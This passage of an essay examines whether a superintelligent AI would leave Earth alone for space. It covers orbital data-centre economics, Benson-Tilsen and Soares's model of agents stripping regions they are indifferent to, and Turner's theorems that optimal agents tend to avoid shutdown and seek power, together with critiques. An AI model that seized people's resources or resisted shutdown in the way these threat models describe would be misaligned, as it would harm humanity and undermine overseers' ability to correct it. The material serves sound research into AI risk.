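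He was blunter two years later in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's interview with him for Wired. In his scenario, the orphaned research divisions become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They compete until they have turned all the local material into machines and are using all the available sunlight, then expand towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and it didn't trouble him because he saw the machines as our children.

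Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* explains why robots that left Earth would come back. As robots spread, less of their territory is empty frontier, so their success depends more on making better use of the matter they already have. Nearby matter that nobody has put to good use then becomes attractive, including a planet left in its natural state.

Exponential growth would quickly use up even the billionfold increase in sunlight that Schmidhuber cites. Suppose that machines begin by using as much sunlight as falls on Earth, and that a billion times as much is available. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, so the machines would need all the sunlight in 30 years if their energy use doubled every year, and in 300 years if it doubled every ten. An AI might stop growing long before then, but in that case its goals or circumstances would have protected us, rather than the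 size of space.

Humans could also end the separation. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to an online discussion, Finney (1997) summed up Moravec's view as "temporary stability", in which the AIs leave Earth alone while their skills mature. He contrasted it with the war that Hugo de Garis predicted, in which the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines and the Terrans pursue them. The Cosmists would then need weapons as soon as possible. If people on Earth fear the machines developing in the asteroid belt, distance may not prevent a war for long.

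### Lovelock's machines need a living planet

James Lovelock thought humans would be safe for nearly the opposite reason. He proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings work together as a system that keeps Earth habitable. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he predicts the rise of "cyborgs", electronic beings that will design and build themselves, starting from today's AI systems. They would live on Earth, and "initially at least" they would need "us and the whole organic world" to keep the planet cool as the Sun heats it. He expects no war between cyborgs and humans because each side would need the other.

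The machines would stop needing organic life to cool the planet if they found another way to do it, such as a sunshade in orbit, or moved somewhere else. Lovelock seems to have accepted this. He hoped that humans and the rest of organic life could enjoy "a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the transition" to inorganic life, and he had no solution for how to negotiate with beings that would see us roughly as we see plants. He thought they might put live humans on display, much as Kew Gardens displays plants to Londoners.

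Even while the machines need organic life, they mostly need species other than humans. Forests, algae and microbes take carbon dioxide out of the air, and did so long before humans existed. People currently add far more carbon dioxide than they remove. A machine that followed Lovelock's reasoning would have grounds to protect the Amazon and the plankton, and might see the people burning the forest as a problem. Lovelock writes as if "us" and "the whole organic world" were inseparable, but he gives no reason in the extract why the machines couldn't keep other species without keeping humans.

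Tipler's argument works only if machines don't need Earth, while Lovelock's works only if they do. Neither applies to machines that stay on Earth but don't need living things. Those machines would use the same planet as us and have no reason of their own to keep it habitable for us.

### Is space a better place for machines?

Step 4 assumes that space is attractive enough to draw machines away, and sunlight is the best reason to think so. By Bardi's figures, a panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, about seven times the average of roughly 200 that the best sites on the ground get after losses. He puts the practical advantage higher, at ten to fifteen times. Most low orbits pass through Earth's shadow, but a satellite can avoid nearly all of it by following the line between day and night.

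Machines in space also avoid rain, mud, dust storms and rust. Moravec overstated the case, though, when he called the sunlit vacuum as benign for electronics as it is lethal for organic life. Fast particles from the Sun and beyond wear chips down over the years and occasionally flip a bit in memory. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Kees van Berkel, 2026) describes how Google fired a proton beam at one of its AI chips to test its resistance to radiation. A chip in a suitable orbit, shielded by about 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in five years, which Google's researchers thought acceptable. Chips built to withstand more radiation are expensive and several generations out of date. Engineers can manage radiation damage to ordinary chips in space, as they can manage corrosion on Earth.

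Cooling is harder than the word "space" suggests. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a computer, but a vacuum doesn't conduct heat, however cold it is. A machine in space can only radiate its heat away as infrared light. For an ideal flat panel that radiates from both sides, the formula is:

heat shed in watts = 2 × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the panel's area in square metres, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K, or about 27°C, each square metre of panel radiates 2 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 920 watts. A data centre that uses one gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces, turns almost all of it into heat, so it needs about 1.1 square kilometres of panel.

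The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter panel sheds much more. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has said that AI chips are designed to work at 370 K, just below the boiling point of water. An ideal panel at that temperature would shed more than twice as much heat per square metre.

Real radiators perform much worse than ideal ones because they absorb some heat from the Sun and Earth and run cooler than the chips they serve. In the engineering study *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that one megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes pumping water through panels of about two metres by three, each of which would shed about 2 kilowatts and keep the electronics at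 around 80°C.

| Radiator | Heat shed per square metre | Area for one gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal, two-sided, at 300 K | 920 W | 1.1 km² |
| Ideal, two-sided, at 370 K | 2,130 W | 0.5 km² |
| Turyshev's base case | 400 W | 2.5 km² |
| Tethered design | about 330 W | 3 km² |

The radiators are large, but so are the solar panels. A gigawatt takes about 2.5 square kilometres of panels on van Berkel's assumptions and about 5.6 on Turyshev's, so the radiators make the structure perhaps one and a half to two times as big, but not impossible to build.

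In *Space-CIM* (2026), engineers at Iowa State University simulated AI chips with limited radiators and found severe hot spots that forced the chips to slow down. As one remedy, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that each panel of one to four square metres gets rid of its own heat without pumps.

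### Data centres in orbit

Companies are working on these designs for data centres in space because they are short of electricity and building sites on the ground. Their reasons have nothing to do with AI leaving Earth. In October 2025, Musk estimated that within two or three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". SpaceX asked the American communications regulator in February 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), Blue Origin has filed for 51,600, Google's Project Suncatcher could launch its first satellites as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace has similar plans. So far these projects are mostly filings and designs, plus a few small tests in orbit.

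Musk's longer-term plan is to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. Van Berkel estimates that 10,000 tonnes would take about 50 launches of Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, so a million tonnes would take about 5,000, or nearly 14 a day. In 2025 SpaceX launched its smaller Falcon rockets 12 to 16 times a month.

The cost of putting a data centre in orbit depends mainly on the launch price and the weight of the satellites. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth costs $35–60 billion to build. Musk's figures work out to 10 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, or 10,000 tonnes for a gigawatt. If Starship lowers the launch price to $200 per kilogram, as van Berkel expects, launching that weight would cost $2 billion.

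But by van Berkel's own estimates, SpaceX's current communications satellites weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 for a complete orbital data centre. Turyshev calculates that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre can compete with one on the ground only if building and launching it costs no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram in total. SpaceX's advertised price for a Falcon 9 launch is about $3,400 per kilogram, so launching a gigawatt would cost roughly $135 billion, not including the cost of building the satellites. At Starship's hoped-for price, the launch would cost $8 billion. The economics haven't changed yet, but they could change a lot within a few years.

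Free sunlight in space saves a data centre relatively little money. Van Berkel estimates that electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth costs about $0.6 billion a year, a small sum compared with the cost of building it. The savings on cooling systems and electrical equipment could be larger.

Hardware is also easier to repair on the ground, where a technician can walk over and replace a broken part. Turyshev assumes that nobody will service satellites in orbit, so their owners have to replace them. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, and a gigawatt would take about 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. The operator would have to launch about 2,000 replacements a year, or more than five a day, to maintain that capacity.

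Computers can also exchange data more easily on Earth. Developers train large AI models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In a data centre, thick bundles of cable can connect everything to everything else, but van Berkel's satellites use lasers to communicate with their four or six nearest neighbours. He compares the networks by imagining a cut through the middle and counting the links that cross it. About 89 links cross the cut if 8,000 satellites fly in a flat grid, and 400 if the satellites fly in a cube. For 8,000 racks of computers on the ground, at least 4,000 links cross it. He concludes that running trained models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training them on Earth.

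All this concerns machines built on Earth to serve people on Earth. A machine civilisation with its own factories in space would have no launch costs and no customers on the ground to send answers to. Turyshev himself thinks orbital computing makes most sense at first for processing data that is already in space. Bardi points out that the Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium and the asteroids have iron and nickel. Copper and some other metals are harder to find there than on Earth, where geological activity has concentrated them into convenient ores. If a factory in the asteroids could copy itself once a year, there would be about a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty.

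But somebody has to build the first one, and for now every advanced chip is made on Earth. Space may well become the better place for machines eventually, but when they first become powerful enough to threaten us, their chip factories, mines, power stations and spare parts will probably still be on Earth.

### Preferring space is not the same as leaving Earth alone

The first gap in the argument is that machines start on Earth. A blogger who finds most talk of superintelligence absurd reluctantly makes this objection to Svedic in World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015). A superintelligent AI would need a great deal of space and energy, and humans currently control both. It might eventually leave us alone, but first it would have to get them from people who may not want to give them up.

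An AI that wanted to leave Earth could ask people for help. Companies already want to put computers in orbit at their own expense, so it might find many willing to help and never need to take anything by force. This is perhaps the strongest argument for a peaceful departure. It depends on the AI being patient enough to wait for that help, and on people trusting the AI, or at least not knowing what it planned to do once it was out of reach.

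The second gap is between steps 4 and 5. When Vice put Svedic's idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he answered with the paperclip maximiser. Svedic had suggested that Earth probably isn't a very good place to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replied, in the article on cur.at, that the machine always wants one more paperclip, and "Earth's resources can be used to make more paperclips". Even if it had already converted the rest of the universe, it would take Earth's resources too, unless doing so put other paperclips at risk. Researchers have since answered Tipler with a formal model along these lines. James Barrat, author of a book on the dangers of AI, told Vice that an AI would want the same things as us, including energy, chemical elements and cash.

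To close this gap, defenders of the argument must replace step 5 with a stronger claim, that anything machines could still gain from Earth is worth less to them than the trouble of taking it. This claim has some merit, because lifting copper out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy and people would resist. But a machine that already has mines and power stations on Earth can use them without lifting anything, and a sufficiently powerful one might overcome human resistance with little trouble.

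Machines in orbit would still affect Earth. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave a fine dust of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of burning satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees. Musk's plan would eventually mean about a hundred times that tonnage.

Tipler expected AIs to colonise the Moon and Mars, or perhaps to "take the planets apart". He thought they would spare Earth because they would have the entire universe to expand into. But the same reasoning would apply to Mars, which he thought they might take apart anyway.

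## Would an AI take resources from a place it does not care about?

Tipler expected AIs to leave Earth alone because they would have the rest of the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model partly to answer him. In their model, an agent with no preferences about a region still takes resources from it whenever they are more useful to the agent elsewhere than what it uses up to get them. This holds even if the agent already has plenty of resources elsewhere.

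Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A common objection to such work is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They reply that someone playing chess against a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can be very confident that it will win. Similarly, we might be able to predict that an agent will gather resources without knowing how.

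They describe their proofs as easy, and expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Writing the argument as mathematics lets readers check what must be true of an agent and its surroundings for the conclusion to follow.

### The model

The universe in the model consists of separate regions. Suppose region 1 is Earth, region 2 is the Moon and region 3 is the asteroid belt. Each region is always in one of a finite number of states. At every time step the agent takes an action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action:

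next state of region i = Tᵢ(action in region i, present state of region i)

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it can divide among the regions or keep in reserve. What it can do in a region depends on what it sends there, though doing nothing is always free. Resources include energy and raw materials, but also tools and know-how, so a factory counts as a resource if it lets the agent turn ore into something else. The model can include space travel too. Until the agent has spent the resources that the trip requires, its actions have no effect in a distant region. Each region may use up what the agent sends, give it back, or give back more:

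next stock = resources in reserve + resources that come back from all the regions

The agent's utility function gives each region its own score and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, so the agent ranks plans only by their outcomes. It picks a plan with the highest total among those its resources allow.

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same number in every state. For example, an agent indifferent to Earth gives it the same score whether it is covered in rainforest, paved over or burnt. The agent may still have reasons to act on Earth, but only to get what it wants in other regions.

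Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region in which every step gives back at least the resources it uses, and at least one step also gives back something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes energy but later returns it. Strictly speaking, the definition doesn't cover this example, because a half-finished panel has not returned any energy yet. The example does fit if each time step is long enough for a panel to return the energy used to make it.

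A cheap lunch must also be compatible with the agent's other plans, so it can use only resources that the agent doesn't need in other regions at the time.

### Three theorems

Theorem 1 is about what an indifferent agent might do. Suppose that the agent is indifferent to region i, that b is an optimal plan, and that region i offers a cheap lunch compatible with b. Then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from region i. If b itself takes nothing from region i, and b′ is the same plan with the lunch added, then

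U(b′) = U(b)

This is because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so the agent can act as before everywhere else. The lunch may change the state of region i, but it can't change that region's score. The total therefore stays the same, and b′ is as good as b. If the lunch is free, this holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

This result is weak on its own, because it means an indifferent agent would object neither to strip-mining Earth nor to leaving it alone.

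Theorem 2 gives the agent a reason to choose. Let u be the highest score it can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Let v be the score it can reach in those other regions with the resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region i. If the agent is indifferent to region i, then:

if v > u, every optimal plan takes resources from region i

To see why, let k be the fixed score of region i. A plan that takes nothing from region i scores at most u + k in total, while a plan that includes the lunch scores v + k. Since v is larger than u, any optimal plan must take something from region i.

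Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about region i, up to a point. Let Δ be the difference between the region's best possible score and its worst, which is the most the agent could lose there. Then:

if v > u + Δ, every optimal plan takes resources from region i

In the worst case for the agent, taking the lunch leaves region i in its worst state, while taking nothing would have left it in its best. The agent then loses Δ in region i but gains v − u elsewhere, which is more than it loses.

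In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. In terms of Theorem 3, his Δ is larger than anything he could gain with the money. How large an AI's Δ would have to be to protect humanity depends on how much Earth is worth to the AI.

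Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in their introduction that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Their theorems show only that an optimal plan takes something from a region the agent is indifferent to. An agent that took one truckload of ore from Earth and never came back would fit that result. MIRI is more careful in *New paper*, its announcement of the work, which states that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to justify whatever it takes to extract them.

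An agent has no reason to stop at one truckload of resources if a second would also raise its total. It stops when nothing left in the region is worth taking, so less of the region survives if the agent can use more of it.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with what they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of symbols, and each symbol is a 0, a 1 or an X. The 0s and 1s are parts of the region that are still in order, while an X is a part that the agent has used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. It wants 1s, and it may care about some regions more than others:

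U = sum over regions of (weight of the region × number of 1s in it at the end)

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. Humans live in region h, which starts as 0110, and region a starts as 0000. The agent starts with no energy and assigns a weight of 1 to region a and 0 to region h.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn some of region a to improve the rest. Burning two bits yields enough energy to flip the other two, so region a ends as XX11, with a utility of 2. It can't do better, because burning one bit yields energy for only one flip, and burning three leaves only one bit to flip. If it burns all four bits of h instead, it can flip all of region a to 1111, with a utility of 4. So u is 2, v is 4, and the agent burns all of h.

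Now suppose the agent gives h some weight, w. The table compares leaving h alone with three ways of using or changing it.

| What the agent does | h ends as | a ends as | Utility | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.75 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves h alone | 0110 | XX11 | 2 + 2w | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Burns all of h | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | **4** | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Burns only the 0s in h | X11X | X111 | 3 + 2w | 3 | 3.5 | **4.5** | 7 |
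| Fills h with 1s | 1111 | XXX1 | 1 + 4w | 1 | 2 | 4 | **9** |

The highest number in each column is in bold, and no plan outside the table beats it. At a weight of 0.25, the agent still strips h. It can lose at most four 1s there, each worth 0.25, so Δ = 1. Theorem 3 applies because v = 4 is larger than u + Δ = 3.

At a weight of 0.75, Δ is 3, so Theorem 3 no longer applies. The agent keeps the two 1s in h but still burns the two 0s, which it values only as fuel. At a weight of 2, it burns three of the four bits in region a and uses the energy to flip both 0s in h and the last bit of region a. It ends up with four 1s in h, worth 8, and one in region a, worth 1, for a total of 9.

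Suppose the people in h like their region the way it is, as 0110. The agent won't leave it like that at any weight, even 2, because burning just the two 0s always scores 1 more than leaving h alone. It uses the region as fuel if it cares little about h, and remakes it to suit itself if it cares a lot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think something similar would happen to us, because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences would be independent of them.

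The Bit Universe makes this look more inevitable than it is, because the agent can only want 1s. Suppose instead that its score in h is w times the number of bits that still match 0110. Leaving h alone then scores 2 + 4w, which is more than any other plan when w is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.75, for example, leaving h alone scores 5, while stripping it scores 4 and burning half of it scores 4.5. So moderate concern for the right thing would keep people safer than intense concern for something slightly different.

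Thorstad objects that the agent in the Bit Universe doesn't choose its own weights. Presumably its human designers do, and they could easily give the human region, h, a large one. The agent would then move resources into h from elsewhere, which doesn't obviously harm anyone. He is right that the theorems give no reason to expect designers to choose badly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't prove that an AI's preferences would be independent of ours. But a large weight alone is not enough, because at a weight of 2 the agent moves resources into h and uses them to turn 0110 into 1111.

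### What is Earth worth to a machine that has the Sun?

Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but not especially novel, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well. He gives the example that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. His complaint is fair if the theorems are supposed to show that AI in general is dangerous, but they are still somewhat useful as a reply to Tipler.

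Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth has plenty worth taking. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things and other biomass. They cite Robert Freitas's 2000 study of how fast microscopic, self-copying machines could consume the biosphere.

The estimate for living things fits well with a later one for the whole planet. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. At 35 billion joules per tonne, this comes to 19.2 × 10²¹ joules. Nearly all of it is on land, and dividing by Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land gives about 1.3 × 10⁸ joules per square metre.

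By these figures, ten days of sunlight bring as much energy to a patch of ground as all the living things on it contain. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the light would collect that much in 50 days. A machine that needed energy would therefore get more from the land than from the forest on it.

None of this amounts to much next to the Sun. According to IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), a set of standard values from the International Astronomical Union, the Sun gives off 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. We can work out how long it takes to give off as much energy as the biosphere stores:

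19.2 × 10²¹ joules ÷ 3.828 × 10²⁶ joules per second ≈ 0.00005 seconds

Everything alive on Earth stores about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second. Earth also intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, based on standard values for the planet's radius and the strength of the sunlight that reaches it.

This is the best case for Tipler's view, and it explains why the idea of an AI fighting over Earth can seem silly. But the agent in the model doesn't have to choose between Earth and space. Suppose it already has an amount S of energy from space, and that Earth would yield an amount e at a cost of c. It compares:

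S + e − c with S

S appears on both sides and cancels out, so the agent takes Earth's energy if e is larger than c, no matter how large S is.

The same result holds in the Bit Universe. Suppose we add a third region, outer space, with 1,000 bits that all start as 0, and give it the same weight as region a. The agent now has 1,004 bits to improve across the two regions. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn half of them to flip the other half, which gives a utility of 502. If it also burns the four bits in h, it needs to burn only 500 of its 1,004 bits and can flip the other 504. Stripping h therefore adds 2 to its utility, the same as before we added outer space. That is now only 0.4% of the total, but the agent gains nothing by giving it up.

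But suppose the agent cares only about region a, and gives both outer space and h a weight of 0. It can then burn four bits from space and flip all of region a to 1111. Burning h as well would add nothing, because the agent has no 0s left that it wants to change. Only Theorem 1 applies, so the agent is free to strip h but has no reason to. If stripping h had even a very small downside, the agent would prefer to leave it alone.

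Tipler's argument works if space has enough resources to satisfy the agent, but fails if the agent can always use more. Earth is safe from the second kind of agent only if taking its resources would use up more than the agent would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would be very hard to show, since humans have so easily gained a surplus from the biosphere.

The history of the biosphere supports the argument that an AI would take resources from a place it does not care about. According to Schramski and colleagues, humans have reduced the energy in living things by about 45% over the last 2,000 years, from 35 × 10²¹ joules to 19.2 × 10²¹. Most of the people who cleared forests had nothing against trees, and many must have liked them, but they valued the land more as fields.

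The remaining energy is still large by human standards. Humanity used about 0.53 × 10²¹ joules in 2013, and the biosphere stores enough to last about 36 years at that rate. If a machine had to spend 90% of this energy on collecting it, the rest would still last humanity more than three and a half years.

The separate-habitats argument is somewhat stronger if a machine has no idle resources to use on Earth. Suppose it has a fixed number of robots, and each robot collects more energy in the asteroid belt than it could on Earth. The machine should send all of them to the asteroids. Harvesting Earth would then require taking robots away from better work, even though the harvest would yield more energy than it used.

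This would protect Earth only while every new robot was more useful elsewhere. A machine that keeps building robots will eventually run out of better places to send them. And a machine that starts on Earth may need Earth's resources to reach the asteroids.

### What the model leaves out

The theorems prove that an agent takes a worthwhile cheap lunch if there is one, but not that Earth would be one, and people could do a lot to prevent it from being one. If overcoming human resistance used up more resources than Earth could yield, there would be no cheap lunch in the human region and none of the theorems would apply. Humans got their surplus from forests, rivers and fish, which couldn't organize a defense. An AI might overcome people as easily as people cut down trees, but this is an assumption about how powerful it would be, which the theorems don't establish.

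Sienicki and Sienicki argue that if an agent keeps all its old options and uses up nothing to gain new ones, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, since it can ignore the new options. But acquiring any resource takes time, may change the agent's surroundings and can provoke a response, and these effects can leave the agent worse off.

The model has little room for such a response, because events in one region affect the others only through the agent's resources. People in region h can increase the resources needed to exploit their own region, but they can't fire a missile at the agent's factories on the Moon. The model may therefore understate the risk to the agent of attacking them. It also leaves out pollution and other spillovers, such as structures around the Sun that darken the sky in region h, so it may understate the danger to people too.

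Adding up separate scores for the regions also excludes some goals an AI could have. For example, an agent might want at least one living planet to survive, without caring which one. How much it valued Earth would then depend on whether life existed elsewhere, which a sum of separate scores can't represent. Partly for reasons like these, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the model gives only limited support to the claim that resources are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He points to the model's discrete regions and its particular rules for how resources produce more resources.

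The agent in the model also knows exactly what each of its plans will lead to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that perfect maximisation nearly requires omniscience, and that their results may not help much in predicting which plans a more limited system would find. They still expect a powerful system that only approximates a maximiser to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how.

Uncertainty could make a big difference to Tipler's case. In the example with outer space, the agent gets 502 if it leaves h alone and 504 if it strips h. Suppose now that the attempt might fail, and that failure would cost the agent everything. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

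probability of success × 504 > 502

This requires a chance of success above 99.6%. For an agent that owned all the Sun's output except Earth's share, the extra sunlight would not be worth more than about a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything. The size of space cancelled out when there was no risk, but now it gives the agent a strong reason to be careful.

An AI that controlled nearly all of the Sun's output would probably have little to fear from people. People could do much more to stop it while it was still on Earth, but it would own very little then, so it would have less to lose and more to gain from taking what they have. Leaving people alone might also be risky if they could build a rival. The case for leaving them alone out of caution is therefore strongest for an AI that has a lot in space and is still vulnerable to humans, and it's not obvious that such an AI would ever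 exist.

Thorstad suggests that designers could make an agent averse to risk, or put an upper limit on its utility. Risk aversion would make no difference in the original model, which has no risks. A limit would help if the agent could reach it, but if its utility kept rising ever more slowly without reaching the limit, the agent would still prefer 504 to 502. Both ideas are more promising if an attack might fail, because an agent that already had nearly everything it could want would be risking a great deal for very little.

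Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge as a limitation that their model has no proper place for other agents. The model can include people only if the agent has some general way to predict what will happen in their region, as it might predict the weather. These people can react to what the agent does, but neither they nor another AI that wants the same asteroid can outguess it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do say that the agent would trade with people, but only as long as trade brought in more than taking what it wanted by force or other means.

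Finally, the agent is a maximiser, and the AI systems people build may or may not choose like one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that all powerful AI is dangerous. They think people could avoid the danger by giving the agent goals that include what humans value, or by building something that doesn't maximise at all.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that, instead of maximising, an agent could "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough. In the two-region example, an agent satisfied with a utility of 2 could leave h alone and flip two bits in region a, but it could also strip h, since a utility of 4 is good enough too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficer could be sure of reaching its threshold by building another powerful agent to pursue the goal for it, and that second agent might not be satisfied so easily.

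## Do most goals really lead an AI to seek resources and power?

In the region model, an agent strips a place it doesn't care about only if it can use the resources there. Believers in instrumental convergence think nearly any capable AI could use them. Their view combines three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that an AI will therefore seek it, and that an AI seeking power will harm people.

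Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney notes that survival, resources, information and better thinking all add to power, so the concept covers most of Bostrom's list. Theorists have shown fairly convincingly that power in this sense is useful for many goals. Whether an AI will seek it is much less certain, because that depends on what the AI would have to give up to get it and on how developers train the AI. Whether people would suffer depends on what the AI would use the power for and whom it would have to take it from.

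### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether power-seeking could appear without the evolved instincts that Zador and LeCun say machines lack. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his co-authors studied agents that move between the states of a simple world. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the plan that earns the most reward. They proved that in many such worlds, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

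"Most" has an unusual meaning here, which a simplified version of their example shows. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. It can shut itself down, go left along a corridor to room A, or go right along a corridor to either room B or room C. Wherever it ends up, it stays for good. A very patient agent cares only about the reward in its final state, because its time in the corridor makes no difference in the long run.

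The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in each case the agent heads for the state with reward 3.

| First move | Possible final states | Arrangements in which it is best | Average value of the best final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | Off | 6 of 24 | 1/2 |
| Go left | A | 6 of 24 | 1/2 |
| Go right | B or C | 12 of 24 | 2/3 |

The agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. They prove that keeping options open never loses the vote, whatever reward values we start with. But the vote counts every rearrangement equally, including those no developer would choose.

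The last column shows their measure of power, for rewards that are random numbers between 0 and 1. It is the average amount the agent could achieve from a given state:

POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best total reward from that state − reward of the state itself)

γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents (γ close to 1). For a patient agent, the best of n final states is worth n/(n + 1) on average, or 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two.

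An agent's preference for the corridor with two rooms depends heavily on how much it values later rewards. If it cared only about its next reward, it would have no reason to prefer that corridor, because each corridor is a single state.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result. In a small example, the original theorem guaranteed that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, and they raised this to at least three-quarters. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice for the video game character Pac-Man.

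Even in these models, the most powerful position is not always the best one to aim for. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to three possible final states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them. North offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, north-east is better because it reaches the preferred final state sooner.

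In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a stronger objection to the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and rooms A, B and C remain, the best of the 103 final states is in Dreamland in 97% of the arrangements.

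Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, developers could make them safe by building one. But if a clever agent would regard 100 ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting states is little help in predicting what it will do, whether the argument is about Dreamland or shutdown.

A defender could reply that most goals we worry about concern the outside world, where an agent with factories can do far more than one that counts sheep. That seems right, but it adds an assumption about the agent's goals, and without that assumption the result depends on how finely someone divides up the world.

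### What the theorems mean for trained systems

In reinforcement learning, developers use a reward function to score what a system does, and they adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The theorems treat the reward function as the system's goal. A real system might learn a different goal, or nothing much like a goal.

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner at first predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. Unless AI research changed course, he thought there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

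He has since said that his early account of the theorems gave a very unrealistic picture of reinforcement learning. He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real systems do not follow optimal plans. Reward usually just determines how training updates the system. A footnote in a later version of the 2019 paper says the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. That assumption is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of every system.

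Another researcher had told Turner years earlier that it was misguided to think about optimal plans at all. He argued that you can know almost nothing about how to play the computer game StarCraft perfectly and still know that a program that plays it well won't take over the world. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that he had been very wrong. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about agents that use an internal utility function to choose between plans. By September 2024 he had also become less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment.

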